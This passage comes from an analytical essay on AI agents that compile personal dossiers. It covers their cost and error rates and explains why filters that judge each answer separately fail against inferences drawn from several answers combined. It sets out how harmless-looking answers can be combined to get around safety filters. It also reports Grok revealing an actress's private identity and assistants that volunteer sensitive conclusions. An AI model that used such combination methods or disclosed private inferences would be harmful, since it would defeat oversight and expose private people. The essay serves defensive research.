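The investigators would need nearly 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person. For the same $284,000, a client could run the agent on 17,750 people. The cost gap is proportionally a little wider for full dossiers. Producing 1,000 of them would cost about $100,000 with the agent and about $2.2 million with investigators working 30 hours on each.

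The agent's later answers cost more than its first ones. With about 13 questions per person, the first $16 buys correct answers at roughly $2.30 each, and the next $54 buys more at about $19 each. Even these harder answers cost less than half as much as the investigators' answers, which cost about $41 each.

A lower price matters because people usually pay for an investigation only if they expect the answer to be worth more than it costs. A landlord who would pay $50 to learn about a prospective tenant would not hire an investigator for $284, but might run an agent for $16. Anyone whose private life is worth between $16 and $284 to somebody else therefore loses protection. A politician or a rich man in a divorce loses less, since his opponents could already justify the higher price.

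People could try to make themselves more expensive to investigate. In a test with one volunteer, the researchers planted false information online, including a fictional girlfriend thanked in a paper's acknowledgements, a wrong birth year and altered internship dates. The agent detected that someone was deliberately confusing the record. Only the fictional girlfriend had any effect, raising the agent's spending by just 5%, or $5 on a $100 dossier.

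A human investigator can also refuse a client who seems dangerous. AI assistants could do the same, and 42% of the participants thought they should usually refuse to profile people, while 14% thought they should usually help. Assistants do not always refuse. CyberScoop reported that Grok, xAI's chatbot, revealed the legal name and address of an adult film actress who had used a stage name since 2012. She said her legal name had not been public before, and that other AI tools then spread her details across the internet. It's unclear whether Grok inferred the name or repeated it from an obscure page.

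### Errors in the dossiers

Nearly 97% of the volunteers found at least one error in their dossier. In a closer check of 20 dossiers, about 3% of the claims were false and about another 2% could not be settled. These figures are compatible because the dossiers are long. If each claim independently has a 3% chance of being false, a dossier with *n* claims contains at least one error with probability 1 − 0.97ⁿ. That probability reaches 97% at about 115 claims, and a 12,800-word dossier could easily contain more.

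Some errors were harmless. The agent attributed a Facebook account to a volunteer's sister when a family had created it for their cat. But it also wrongly accused a participant of exaggerating their achievements, an accusation that the participant said could end a career. Participants or researchers assessed some of the false statements for harm and judged 13% of those potentially very harmful.

In a dossier of 200 claims, about six would be false. In 1,000 such dossiers, there would be about 6,000 false claims, nearly 800 of them potentially very harmful. An employer reading one of these dossiers would have trouble spotting the false claims, because the true ones around them would make the whole dossier seem reliable.

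### Searching a whole population for a rare few

In the earlier example of pregnant shoppers, about three in four flags were wrong. That proportion can be much higher when the trait is rarer. Suppose a government wants to find the 100 people in a city of 1,000,000 adults who have leaked documents to a journalist. It spends $16 million running an agent on everyone. The agent flags 90 of the 100 leakers, but also 3% of the other 999,900 people.

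The government then has 30,087 suspects, of whom 29,997 are innocent. Only about one suspect in 334 is guilty, although the agent has judged about 97% of the population correctly. The table shows how rarely the agent would have to make mistakes for the list to be useful.

| Innocent people wrongly flagged | False accusations | Share of accusations that are right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 in 100 | 29,997 | 0.3% |
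| 1 in 1,000 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 10 | 90% |

The 3% in this example is only an illustration, because Paleka and colleagues measured the share of claims that were false, not the share of innocent people an agent would accuse of a particular act. The second figure could be much lower, especially if the agent could decline to answer when the evidence was weak. But it would have to be about 3,000 times lower for nine in ten accusations to be right.

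The government could run the agent again on the 30,087 suspects. If the second run's errors were independent of the first's, about 900 innocent people and 81 leakers would remain, so about 8% of the accusations would be right. But an agent that has confused two people with the same name may well do so again. Human investigators would make different mistakes, but at $284 per suspect they would cost about $8.5 million. A government that saved this money by skipping the check would leave nearly 30,000 innocent people under suspicion.

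The same error rates matter much less if the searcher already has a short list of suspects. Suppose ten officials saw the leaked document and one of them leaked it. On average, the agent would flag 0.9 leakers and 0.27 innocent officials, so about 77% of its accusations would be right. A cheap agent is therefore more dangerous to a real leaker when the government has few suspects, because in a search of a million people almost everyone it accused would be innocent.

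### Answers that no investigator found

Of the 88 questions, the agent answered 15 that none of the investigators could, so the difference between them was not only one of cost. The agent's score of 78% corresponds to about 69 correct answers. If these include the 15, at least one investigator also found each of the other 54, so professionals working for an afternoon could find nearly four fifths of what the agent found.

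The remaining 15 answers are the best evidence that the agent can do something new, but a simpler explanation is that the investigators ran out of time. They had about four hours per person, and the volunteers thought a full dossier would take about 30 hours. An investigator with a week might have found most of the missing answers. The researchers could test this by giving the investigators those 15 questions again with no time limit and counting how many they still could not answer.

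The published examples suggest that few of the conclusions would be beyond a person's reach. Anyone can see that two relationships overlapped once the dates are side by side, and a person could decode a street name in an email domain. About 12% of the volunteers doubted that a specialist could have compiled their dossier, but their surprise is weak evidence of what a specialist can do. The Australian researchers report that their models sometimes inferred traits from advertisements better than people did. Each user had seen nearly 490 advertisements on average, so some of that advantage may also come from the limits of people's patience.

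The evidence so far therefore supports Paleka's view that a skilled person could in principle find almost everything the agent found, but not the further claim that nothing new is exposed. The volunteer's affair had stayed hidden even though the clues could be found. At the investigators' hourly rate, a 30-hour search for it would have cost about $2,200. Few people would have paid that much to look into an ordinary person's past without already suspecting something, but at $100, someone could do it out of curiosity.

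## Whether checking each output separately can limit what the outputs reveal together

Each of the dates that exposed one volunteer's affair was harmless on its own. A company supplying them to the agent could have checked each date before releasing it, and would probably have approved them all. Per-output filters share this weakness, and its seriousness depends on how much several approved answers can reveal together. Computer scientists have studied that question since the 1970s.

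### The case for judging answers one at a time

Per-output filters take little computation. Filtering 100 answers means processing 100 answers, while rechecking the whole conversation after each one means processing 5,050. Filters also need no record of the user. Someone who opens ten accounts can evade a check that relies on each account's history, but the same per-output filter applies to all ten. A history-aware defence also creates a log that the company must protect from leaks, and a log of everything a person has asked a chatbot could easily reveal an illness or a planned divorce.

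Filters are also good at stopping direct disclosure. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) criticise safety checks that judge single answers, but accept that output filters could greatly limit many well-known tricks for getting forbidden answers from a model. Even if the user disguises the request or approaches it gradually, the model still has to write the forbidden answer, which a filter can recognise.

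A filter can prevent an inference from several facts by blocking one that the inference needs. In the invented Fort Alder test, a model rarely named the secret airfield without the air freight tender, so blocking the tender would remove most of the danger. This works only if someone knows in advance that the tender matters and no other document supplies the same fact.

### A secret that neither half reveals

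Sometimes even a perfect filter would flag no single piece as dangerous. Let *S* be a secret bit that records the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a battalion is about to deploy. It is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and both are equally likely. Someone tosses a fair coin and records the result, *X*, as 0 or 1. They then write down *Y*, which equals *S* if *X* is 0 and the opposite of *S* if *X* is 1. The four possible combinations of *S* and *X* are equally likely.

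| Coin toss *X* | Secret *S* | *Y* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

A reader who learns only that *Y* is 1 can rule out the top and bottom rows. In the two rows that remain, *S* is 1 once and 0 once, so the reader still has to guess. Learning only *X* doesn't help either, so each value alone gives zero bits of information about *S*. But a reader who knows both *X* and *Y* can find the right row and read off the secret, which is one bit.

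A filter that blocks every answer carrying more than some number of bits about *S* will therefore pass both *X* and *Y*, even if the threshold is zero. The same method can hide a 1,000-bit message behind 1,000 coin tosses, and the two strings together reveal the whole message. Someone could also split one bit across ten values so that any nine of them reveal nothing, which would defeat even a filter that checked each answer together with the previous eight.

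The chain rule of information theory shows where the bit comes from:

I(*S*; *X*, *Y*) = I(*S*; *X*) + I(*S*; *Y* | *X*)

The left side is the information that *X* and *Y* together give about *S*. On the right, I(*S*; *X*) is the information from *X* alone, which is zero. The last term is the information that *Y* gives to someone who already knows *X*, which is one bit. A per-output filter measures I(*S*; *Y*), the information *Y* gives to someone who knows nothing else. The two are related as follows:

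I(*S*; *Y* | *X*) = I(*S*; *Y*) + I(*X*; *Y* | *S*) − I(*X*; *Y*)

In this example, the right side is 0 + 1 − 0. Someone who knows *S* can work out *Y* from *X*, so *X* and *Y* share one bit once *S* is known, but none otherwise. The filter misses this connection because it never compares *X* and *Y*. The correction can also be negative. If the second answer repeats the first, the total is less than the sum of what each answer reveals separately.

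### Salary totals and trackers

Ordinary statistics can behave in much the same way as coin tosses. Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979) showed in *The Tracker* that refusing questions about very small groups almost always fails to protect individuals in a database, though many database designers in the 1970s believed it would work. Their example is an invented university college with 12 employees, including five women. The database gives totals but not the names or individual salaries below.

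| Name | Department | Position | Salary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cook | Mathematics | Professor | $25,000 |
| Dodd | Computer science | Professor | $15,000 |
| Flynn | Statistics | Professor | $22,000 |
| Irons | Computer science | Student | $3,000 |
| Knapp | Mathematics | Professor | $25,000 |

Suppose the database refuses to give a salary total for fewer than two people or more than ten. A questioner knows that Dodd is the only female computer science professor but can't ask for her salary directly. The questioner instead asks for the total for all five women, which is $90,000, and the total for the women who are not computer science professors, which is $75,000. Both groups are within the size limits, so the database releases both totals, and the difference of $15,000 is Dodd's salary.

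The $75,000 works like the coin toss *X*. It hides Dodd's salary inside the larger total until the database also releases the $75,000. Unlike *X* and *Y*, each total reveals a little by itself, since Dodd can't earn more than $90,000, but the two together reveal far more.

Denning and colleagues called the formula that isolates Dodd a tracker. They also found a general tracker, a single medium-sized group that can be used to isolate anyone in the database. In this example, the men can serve as that group. The men and Dodd together earn $119,000, and the women, including Dodd, earn $90,000. The sum, $209,000, counts Dodd twice. The whole college earns $194,000, so Dodd earns the difference, $15,000.

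A general tracker can exist only if the minimum group size is no more than a quarter of the database. A higher minimum would block it, but Denning and colleagues concluded that severe limits on group size would make a database useless for statistics without securing its records. In 1980 Dorothy Denning wrote that most proposed controls on inference were "either easy to circumvent or impractical to implement".

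General knowledge can make a set of totals more revealing. *Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides by Shmatikov, includes an example with three equations, which we can restate in terms of four patients. Exactly one of Ann, Ben and Dan has a certain illness, exactly one of Ben and Cal has it, and exactly one of Ann and Cal has it. The last two statements imply that Ann and Ben are either both ill or both well. They can't both be ill, because only one of Ann, Ben and Dan is, so Dan and Cal are ill. If the same three totals were about salaries, many combinations would fit them. We can identify the ill patients from the totals only because we know that each person either has the illness or doesn't.

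### What a refusal reveals

A database could keep a record of its earlier answers and refuse any question whose answer, combined with them, would reveal a secret. But a refusal can itself reveal information. In another of Shmatikov's examples, a questioner learns that three people's secret numbers add up to 15, then asks for the largest. If the largest is 5, all three numbers must be 5, so the database refuses. If the largest is more than 5, the answer doesn't reveal any one person's number, so the database gives it. A refusal therefore reveals that all three numbers are 5.

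In *Simulatable auditing*, Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005) proposed basing the decision to refuse on the questions and earlier answers, but not on the hidden data. The questioner could then predict every refusal, so a refusal would reveal nothing new. This protection also prevents some useful answers. In the example, the database would have to refuse to give the largest number even if the three numbers were 2, 4 and 9 and the answer would be harmless.

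Filters on language models have the same problem. If a filter blocks a draft answer because the draft mentions a diagnosis, the user may guess that there is a diagnosis. A per-output filter can avoid this leak by blocking every question about a person's health, whatever the true answer is. The court in *Bassiouni* used similar reasoning when it let the CIA refuse to answer questions about harmless files as well as sensitive ones.

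### Why no absolute promise is possible

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that nobody should be able to learn anything about an individual from a statistical database that they couldn't learn without it. Dwork and Naor (2010) proved in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* that no useful database can guarantee this against every possible reader.

They illustrate the problem with the height of the American radio presenter Terry Gross. Suppose her height is a secret, and a database gives the average height of women of each nationality. Someone who knows only that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can work out her height by looking up that average, even if Gross isn't in the database.

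The proof resembles the secret-bit example. Here, *X* is whatever people learn from the database. Dwork and Naor construct auxiliary knowledge, *Y*, by using *X* to disguise the secret. *Y* alone is almost useless for finding the secret, but someone who has both *Y* and access to the database will almost certainly recover it. Adding noise to the database's answers doesn't prevent this if the answers remain accurate enough to be useful. The main condition is that people can't predict the answers. In the simpler version of the proof, the answers must contain somewhat more than three unpredictable bits for each bit of the secret.

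The theorem shows that dangerous auxiliary knowledge could exist, not that anyone has it. Dwork and Naor call their adversary "arguably contrived". For databases, the theorem comes close to proving the premise about mosaics that intelligence agencies and their critics share, but it doesn't show which releases an agency should withhold.

### How differential privacy adds up losses

Dwork and Naor recommend replacing the absolute promise with a comparison. Under differential privacy, a database must behave almost the same whether or not any one person's record is in it. A randomised procedure *K* satisfies the definition with privacy loss ε if, for any two databases *D*₁ and *D*₂ that differ by one record, and any set of results *R*,

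Pr[*K*(*D*₁) ∈ *R*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*K*(*D*₂) ∈ *R*]

If ε is 0.1, including someone's record can make a result at most about 1.1 times as likely. The database's operator usually enforces this limit by adding random noise to each answer. Comparing results with and without one person's record resembles the proposed court test, which compares a model with and without a disputed document.

Losses from separate answers add up. If each answer can change the odds by at most a factor of e^ε, *k* answers together can change them by at most e^(*k*ε). With ε at 0.1, ten answers allow a factor of about 2.7, which still gives some protection, but a hundred allow a factor of about 22,000, which gives practically none. An operator can therefore set a total budget and stop answering when it runs out. This requires only a running total, not a log of what each person asked, but the total has to include answers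 to everyone who might share them.

This rule fails in the secret-bit example. *X* and *Y* each satisfy the definition with ε equal to zero, since neither alone depends on *S*, but together they reveal it. *Y* is the secret with *X* as its noise, so releasing *X* removes the noise. Losses add up reliably only if each answer has fresh noise that no other answer reveals.

The noise also has to be large enough to hide any one person, which makes totals for small groups inaccurate. If the highest salary is $25,000 and ε is 0.1, the standard method adds an average error of $250,000 to a total. An error that size would make the $90,000 total for the five women meaningless. In a city where 100,000 employees earn $1.5 billion, it is less than 0.02% of the total. Differential privacy is therefore much better suited to facts about large populations than to facts about a few people.

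Differential privacy is poorly suited to free text. In a salary table, each person has one record, so it is easy to compare the results with and without that person. In a company's emails, a fact about one person may appear in dozens of messages written by other people. A military secret like the Fort Alder deployment isn't contained in any one person's record. The guarantee weakens as more records contain the fact. If 50 documents contain it and ε is 0.1 per document, including or removing them all can change the probability of an output by a factor of up to e⁵, or about 148.

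Noise is also harder to use in sentences. A little noise can leave a total useful, but it makes a name wrong. And people often ask an assistant about a single record. If a woman asks when her hospital appointment is, the right answer depends entirely on one calendar entry, and differential privacy limits how much an answer can depend on any one entry.

Developers can instead apply differential privacy when they train a model, so that no single training document has much influence. This would give little protection against an inference like the one in *Connecting the Dots*, where about 5,000 statements all pointed to the same city. It also wouldn't have protected Target's customers from inferences about pregnancy, because the shop could learn a general pattern from other women's purchases and apply it to a customer whose records it hadn't used to find that pattern.

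### A limit on leakage from a model's answers

Glukhov and colleagues developed a theory for language models that doesn't depend on separate records. They consider someone who wants the answer to a forbidden question and asks the model permitted questions instead. The leakage depends on how much more confident this person becomes in the correct forbidden answer. If they give it a probability of *p*₀ beforehand and *p*₁ afterwards, the leakage is:

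*p*₁ × log₂(*p*₁ / *p*₀)

The logarithm alone would be about 3.2 bits for both a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% and a rise from 10% to 90%, because both are ninefold increases. Multiplying by *p*₁ makes the leakage about 0.03 bits for the smaller rise and 2.9 bits for the larger. This weighting is sensible because someone who gives the right answer a probability of 0.9% still doesn't know the secret.

To judge a whole system, Glukhov and colleagues average the leakage over the answers that the model might give. They then take the worst case over the questions someone might ask and the beliefs they might start with. A defence meets the limit ε if no single question can leak more than ε in this sense. For *k* questions, they prove that

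total leakage ≤ *k*ε + I(*A*₂; *A*₁ | *S*) + … + I(*A*ₖ; *A*₁, …, *A*ₖ₋₁ | *S*)

*A*₁ is the model's first answer, *A*₂ its second, and so on. The term *k*ε is the total the answers may leak separately. Each remaining term measures how closely one answer is related to the earlier ones once the secret is known. In the secret-bit example, *k*ε is zero and I(*Y*; *X* | *S*) is one bit, so the limit is one bit, exactly what the two values reveal together.

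If the answers are unrelated once the secret is known, the extra terms vanish and a per-output filter limits the total leak. Twenty such answers that each leak at most 0.05 bits can leak at most one bit together. Glukhov and colleagues suggest that this could hold if a single true fact determines every answer. But answers often depend on other unknown facts. Both totals in the salary example include the pay of the other four women, so they are closely related even when Dodd's salary is known. A filter that checks each answer separately can't measure that relationship.

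Averages can also hide large leaks. Suppose someone asks whether a particular adult in the anonymous nurse's city is a nurse. The answer is usually no, which reveals very little, so the average leakage is about 0.08 bits. But a yes reveals 6.6 bits. For the nurse's four facts, the averages add up to about 1.1 bits, while the answers about the nurse reveal 20.9 bits. A filter that allowed an average of one bit per answer could therefore approve every answer needed to identify the nurse.

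### The price of meeting the limit

Glukhov and colleagues also describe a defence, called randomised response, that can meet any chosen limit on a single answer. They adapted it from a survey method for protecting respondents' privacy. The system gives the model's real answer with probability *t* and otherwise sends an empty reply, where

*t* = ε / *L*

*L* is the most that any single answer could leak on average, and *t* is capped at 1. If *L* is 2 bits and the limit is 0.1, *t* is 0.05, so the model answers one question in 20. The system chooses at random when to stay silent, so its silence reveals nothing, unlike the refusals in Shmatikov's example.

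If an empty reply is worthless, the defence leaves the model with a fraction *t* of its usefulness, which is 5% in this case. Suppose the provider wants ten answers to leak no more than 0.1 bits in total. Even if the answers are unrelated once the secret is known, each can leak only 0.01 bits, so the model can answer only one question in 200. A provider could apply the defence only to risky subjects, but it would first have to recognise them and estimate what users already believe.

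Even this defence fails in the secret-bit example. If *X* and *Y* were the only answers anyone could ask for, no single answer would leak anything, so *L* would be zero and the system would give both every time.

Another theorem applies to every defence that meets the limit. From an answer, an honest user can learn at most ε, plus whatever they want to know that the forbidden answer wouldn't tell them, plus any information that makes a questioner more confident in permitted conclusions. The loss is therefore greatest when honest and malicious users want the same fact. If a doctor and a nosy colleague both want to know whether John has heart disease, strict protection against the colleague also restricts the doctor. A student who asks how blood pressure monitors work may lose nothing. Glukhov and colleagues write that effective defences "inevitably" reduce usefulness, but their theorem supports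 this mainly where honest and malicious users want overlapping information.

In one experiment, a model learned more forbidden information by combining answers to harmless-looking questions than by using a common method to trick another model into answering directly.

### Agents that work in sequence

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, study a different arrangement, in which each agent passes its output to the next. Each agent also holds a private fact that the others can't see, and an outsider sees only the last agent's output. Suppose that agent *i*'s output leaks at most ε*ᵢ* bits about its own private fact. Asif and Amiri prove that, for *N* agents, the last output leaks at most

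2^(*N*−1) ε₁ + 2^(*N*−2) ε₂ + … + ε_*N*

bits about all the private facts together. The weight doubles with each step back along the line. For five agents with a limit of 0.1 bits each, the formula gives 3.1 bits. Asif and Amiri interpret this as a sign that leakage from the earliest agents can grow exponentially.

However, the formula gives only an upper limit, and the same assumptions imply a much lower one. The last output can reveal the earlier agents' facts only through the second-to-last output, so it can't reveal more about them than that output did. Repeating this argument back to the first agent shows that the total is at most the plain sum, ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_*N*, which is 0.5 bits for the five agents. Limits on each agent therefore do limit the total under Asif and Amiri's own assumptions.

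Those assumptions are demanding. The private facts must be independent of each other, which is unlikely if one agent holds John's purchases and another holds his insurance claims. The outsider must also see only the last output. Suppose the first agent's private fact is the coin toss *X*, which it passes on, and the second agent's is *S*, which it combines with *X* to produce *Y*. The first output leaks one bit about its agent's fact, and the second leaks none about its own. Someone who sees only *Y* learns one bit, whether *X* and *S* are the same, but someone who sees both outputs learns *X* and *S*, which is two bits and more than the sum of the limits. In Patil and colleagues' example, the questioner receives answers from all three agents, so neither formula applies.

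Asif and Amiri's measurements don't show exponential growth either. For one model answering medical questions, average leakage rose from 0.49 with two agents to 1.05 with five, whereas their formula would give a roughly tenfold increase if every agent had the same limit. They also measured the average amount each agent leaked about its own fact, while the theorem concerns total leakage. Their proposed defence trains each agent to leak less about its own fact, so it too works by limiting individual outputs.

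### What a filter can still guarantee

The table compares the guarantees for ten outputs, each with a limit of 0.1. The limit is in bits, except for differential privacy, where it is the privacy loss ε.

| What we assume | What the ten outputs can reveal at most |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing about how the outputs are related | The whole secret, however long it is |
| The outputs are unrelated once the secret is known | 1 bit on average |
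| Each output is differentially private and has fresh noise | Enough to make a result about 2.7 times as likely because of one person's record |
| Ten agents work in sequence with independent private facts, and an outsider sees only the last output | 1 bit by the simple sum, or 102.3 by Asif and Amiri's formula |

A per-output filter can offer a stronger guarantee if it checks where an answer came from instead of how much it reveals. In the Lee's Market example, the agent read private company files and then included the figure 15% in a web search. If a filter blocked every search influenced in any way by those files, an observer could collect any number of searches and learn nothing about the files' contents that wasn't available elsewhere. The filter wouldn't need a record of earlier searches.

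In the secret-bit example, this filter would block *Y* because *Y* was calculated from *S*, even though it reveals nothing on its own. A filter that checked only *Y* would allow it, because *Y* looks like a random 0 or 1.

Tracing that influence is difficult in practice. An agent might write "roughly a seventh" instead of 15%, or base its next search on something it read but doesn't mention. A company could avoid the problem by giving the searches to a separate agent with no access to the files or to anything derived from them. But that agent couldn't look up a competitor whose name appeared only in the files, even if the company needed that search.

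## What defences that consider the whole history achieve and cost

A filter with a record of earlier answers can catch combinations that a per-output filter misses. In the salary example, a database that kept its first total could calculate that releasing the second would reveal Dodd's pay, and refuse. Supporters of filtering can therefore argue that the method is sound and that engineers have only applied it too narrowly. A filter that checks what a reader could infer from everything disclosed so far can work even when each piece looks harmless.

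A database can do this with arithmetic. For ordinary text, a language model has to judge what the pieces reveal, and someone has to tell it which conclusions to protect. Researchers have recently tested how well models do this, mostly with invented people and companies.

### Agents that share a record of questions

Patil and colleagues built 119 scenarios like the one about John's purchases and insurance claims, in which a questioner has to combine answers from several agents. They paired sensitive conclusions with harmless ones that also required combining tables, so agents that refused everything would score badly. Qwen3-32B always played the questioner, and three different models played the agents. In each cell, the first figure is the percentage of attacks that failed completely, and the second is the percentage of harmless tasks that succeeded.

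| How the agents decided whether to answer | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain chain of thought | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
| With a list of sensitive combinations | 35.8 / 76.4 | 33.7 / 67.3 | 75.9 / 64.4 |
| With the list and earlier questions | 29.8 / 64.4 | 39.1 / 73.9 | 92.1 / 64.0 |
| Also reasoning about the questioner's aims | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
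| One agent votes several times, and any vote can block | 97.1 / 57.4 | 92.7 / 61.0 | 81.1 / 65.6 |
| Agents share their records, and any agent can block | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

With a plain chain of thought, the Qwen and Gemini agents showed no sign of distinguishing secrets from harmless conclusions. The Qwen agents stopped 31.1% of attacks, but 31.1% of harmless tasks failed too.

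Giving these two models a record of earlier questions made little difference. One reason may be that each agent's record covered only the questions it had received, so the agent with the names had no record that someone had just asked another agent about blood pressure monitors. GPT-5 made much better use of the same record, so the model's ability matters as well as the information it has.

Asking the agents to reason about the questioner's aims stopped 89–97% of attacks, but fewer harmless tasks succeeded. The test weighted attacks and harmless tasks equally, whereas real attacks are presumably much rarer. If 1 in 100 tasks were an attack, this method would stop about 60 more attacks per 10,000 tasks than plain reasoning with Gemini. But about 1,300 more harmless tasks would fail, or roughly 20 for each extra attack stopped.

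When the agents shared their records and any one of them could refuse, they stopped 86–90% of attacks without this loss. Most of the improvement in security seems to come from the veto rather than the shared record, because a single agent with several votes and only its own record stopped 97% of attacks with Qwen. The shared record may mainly help agents recognise harmless requests, since success on those requests was higher when agents shared records, by 13 points with Qwen and 9 points with Gemini. With about a hundred scenarios, gaps much smaller than these could easily be due to chance.

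In one scenario, the questioner wanted to find out which employee had flown to Honolulu at the company's expense. Agents that reasoned about the questioner's aims revealed only who had flown. Agents with a shared record also answered a question about how people had paid, then refused to give personal details or say who had approved the trip.

Patil and colleagues gave the questioner a correct plan for every attack, so the results show roughly the most that a questioner of this ability could learn. But the test also favoured the agents in two ways. All except those using a plain chain of thought had a list of the combinations to protect, which a real organisation would have to write in advance. The agents could also treat every question as coming from the same person. Even the best system, Gemini with shared records, got both halves of a pair right only 62% of the time.

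### Secrets in a series of web searches

Gurung and colleagues tried to train the agent itself not to leak private information. Their benchmark, MosaicLeaks, has 1,001 research tasks that combine an invented company's private files with public web pages. Each task is a chain of two to seven questions. The agent needs earlier answers to work out later ones, which is how Lee's Market's private growth figure ended up in a web search on another subject.

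A second model acted as an observer, such as a search provider, that sees all the agent's web searches for a task but nothing else. The researchers measured whether the observer could guess what the agent was researching, answer questions about the private files, or state private facts without questions to guide it. Their headline figure counts a task as leaking if the observer gets any private answer or fact at least partly right, but it excludes guesses about the research topic.

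The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, a small model, before and after two kinds of training.

| Share of tasks (%) | Before training | Trained for success only | Trained with a privacy penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent answers every question correctly | 48.7 | 59.3 | 58.1 |
| Observer guesses the research questions | 51.1 | 63.5 | 24.2 |
| Observer fully answers a private question | 18.7 | 28.5 | 3.5 |
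| Observer fully states a private fact unprompted | 11.7 | 17.1 | 0.6 |
| Headline leakage | 34.0 | 51.8 | 6.5 |

Training for success alone made leakage worse. The agent nearly doubled its web searches, from 3.8 per task to 7.4, which gave the observer more searches to draw inferences from. The privacy penalty reduced leakage from 34.0% to 6.5% while accuracy rose from 48.7% to 58.1%. The penalty didn't cause that rise, because accuracy was about one percentage point higher when the agent was trained without it.

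The penalty depends on a classifier that estimates the probability *P* that a set of searches leaks something. Each time the agent sends a new batch of searches, it receives

penalty = max[0, *P*(new) − 0.5, *P*(all) − max(*P*(earlier), 0.5)]

"Earlier" means the searches for the current question and the one before it, and "all" adds the new batch. Suppose the classifier gives the earlier searches a probability of 0.2, the new batch 0.1, and all of them together 0.9. The penalty is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 because the new batch completes a revealing combination, whereas a penalty based only on the new batch would be zero.

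Gurung and colleagues also trained a version that penalised each batch of searches only for what it revealed by itself. Its leakage was 15.1%, compared with 6.5% for the version that also considered earlier searches, and the two versions were about equally accurate. This is the most direct evidence that considering the history helps, but it comes from one training run of each version. The simpler penalty also catches some combinations, because a batch can contain several searches.

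The trained agent searched more often than the original, but it named the company in 17% of its searches, down from 43%, and included a percentage in 5%, down from 17%. A simple software filter that removed every name, date and number it detected in the untrained agent's searches cut leakage to 3.8%, lower than training did, but accuracy fell to 42.5%. The filter checked each search separately, without using the history. It worked because most private facts about a company are useless to an observer without a name or a figure.

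Another filter removed only the company's name and details that the agent had already seen in private files. With the trained agent, it reduced leakage to 2.0% with almost no loss of accuracy. This filter needs a record of what the agent has read, but not of its past searches.

Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger observer, found leakage in 14% of 100 tasks done by the privacy-trained agent, about twice the rate the original observer found. It also guessed what the agent was researching in 76% of the tasks. The training therefore hid the contents of the files much better than it hid the company's interests. Knowing those interests could be enough to warn a competitor of a planned takeover.

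The test covers three invented companies, and the researchers tried the privacy training only on models with at most 7 billion parameters. In the test, an observer sees every search the agent makes for one task, with no one else's searches mixed in, which probably makes private information harder to protect than in many real situations.

### Conclusions that an assistant states itself

An assistant can also combine the facts itself and put the conclusion in a single answer, as the expense assistant did when it mentioned its user's possible job hunt. Such an assistant already has all the relevant records in its prompt. Qiao and colleagues used TOP-Bench, a set of 1,000 invented tasks that each require records from two to five tools, to measure how often this happens. Six models completed 98.0% of the tasks on average, but in 88.6% of cases their answers stated or clearly implied a sensitive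 conclusion that the task didn't require.

Leakage rose from 78.7% when the task required two tools to 93.4% when it required five. Turning on the chain of thought in four of the models reduced their leakage from 89.4% to 81.4%. Adding privacy instructions then lowered it to 69.8% at best, but the same instructions never lowered it below 86% without a chain of thought. On a separate set of tasks, training Qwen3-32B on examples of good and bad answers reduced leakage from 78.4% to 64.8%.

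Qiao and colleagues wrote the cases so that every record the assistant needed also contained a clue. The 88.6% figure therefore doesn't estimate how often assistants leak in ordinary use, but it does show that a complete history is little help to a model that doesn't recognise which conclusions to leave out.

The clues may also come from separate conversations. In an example from *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an assistant to note an appointment and later mentions a booking code. Later still, the user comes across a public directory that lists the code under a clinic's counselling programme. When the user asks for a packing list for the appointment, the assistant might mention the counselling. No filter could reasonably have stopped the assistant from saving the date, because nothing sensitive depended on it yet.

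The study tested six systems that give assistants a long-term memory, using 288 invented cases. A case counted as a disclosure only if the assistant named the right person, service, place and date in at least two of three attempts. Assistants using these systems disclosed between 5.9% and 13.9% of the secrets. An assistant with the full text of every conversation disclosed 22.9%, and one with no history disclosed none. The table shows how five defences affected A-Mem, the memory system that disclosed the most.

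| Defence | Secrets disclosed (%) | Tasks completed (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 13.9 | 20.1 |
| Instruction to protect privacy | 13.2 | 20.2 |
| Masking personal details in the records | 0 | 5.2 |
| Removing names and codes that link records | 5.6 | 19.2 |
| Retrieving only one record | 0 | 13.2 |
| Filtering the final answer | 0 | 27.8 |

The per-output filter in the last row did better than any of the methods that changed the assistant's memory, because the whole secret appeared in one answer. The filter also had information about what each task permitted the assistant to share. Task completion rose mainly because the filter deleted unrelated personal details, which some tasks required the assistant to leave out. A filter like this wouldn't stop Patil and colleagues' questioner, who collects harmless answers and draws the conclusion elsewhere.

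In a separate comparison, Yang and colleagues removed the links between records and looked only at cases where the service, place and date all remained visible. Disclosure by one memory system still fell from 15.0% to 1.9%, because the assistant could no longer tell that the facts concerned the same person. These links can also be useful for ordinary tasks, and the assistant refused more requests without them.

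Another defence checks where an answer came from, as in the filter that would block any search influenced by Lee's Market's files. To do this across conversations, the assistant must label each piece of information it saves with its source and where it may go. In their survey of the field, *Agents That Know Too Much*, Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) conclude that only this type of defence covers both compositional leakage and inferences across conversations, which they consider the least protected risks. But someone has to choose each label when the information is saved, and a cautious label on the appointment date would also prevent the assistant from giving it to a taxi firm.

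### Rewriting text before publication

People who post online can change their text before publishing it to limit what readers infer, since they can't rely on a company to filter those inferences. In current tools, one model guesses the author's traits and identifies the words that revealed them. Another model edits those words, and the process repeats.

A tool by Yan and colleagues reduced GPT-4o's accuracy on SynthPAI from 70.6% to 33.9%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 67.5% to 34.7%. In a test on other synthetic comments, a model scored the edited text 81 to 87 out of 100 for how well it kept its meaning and readability, compared with 88 to 92 for an older tool that hid less.

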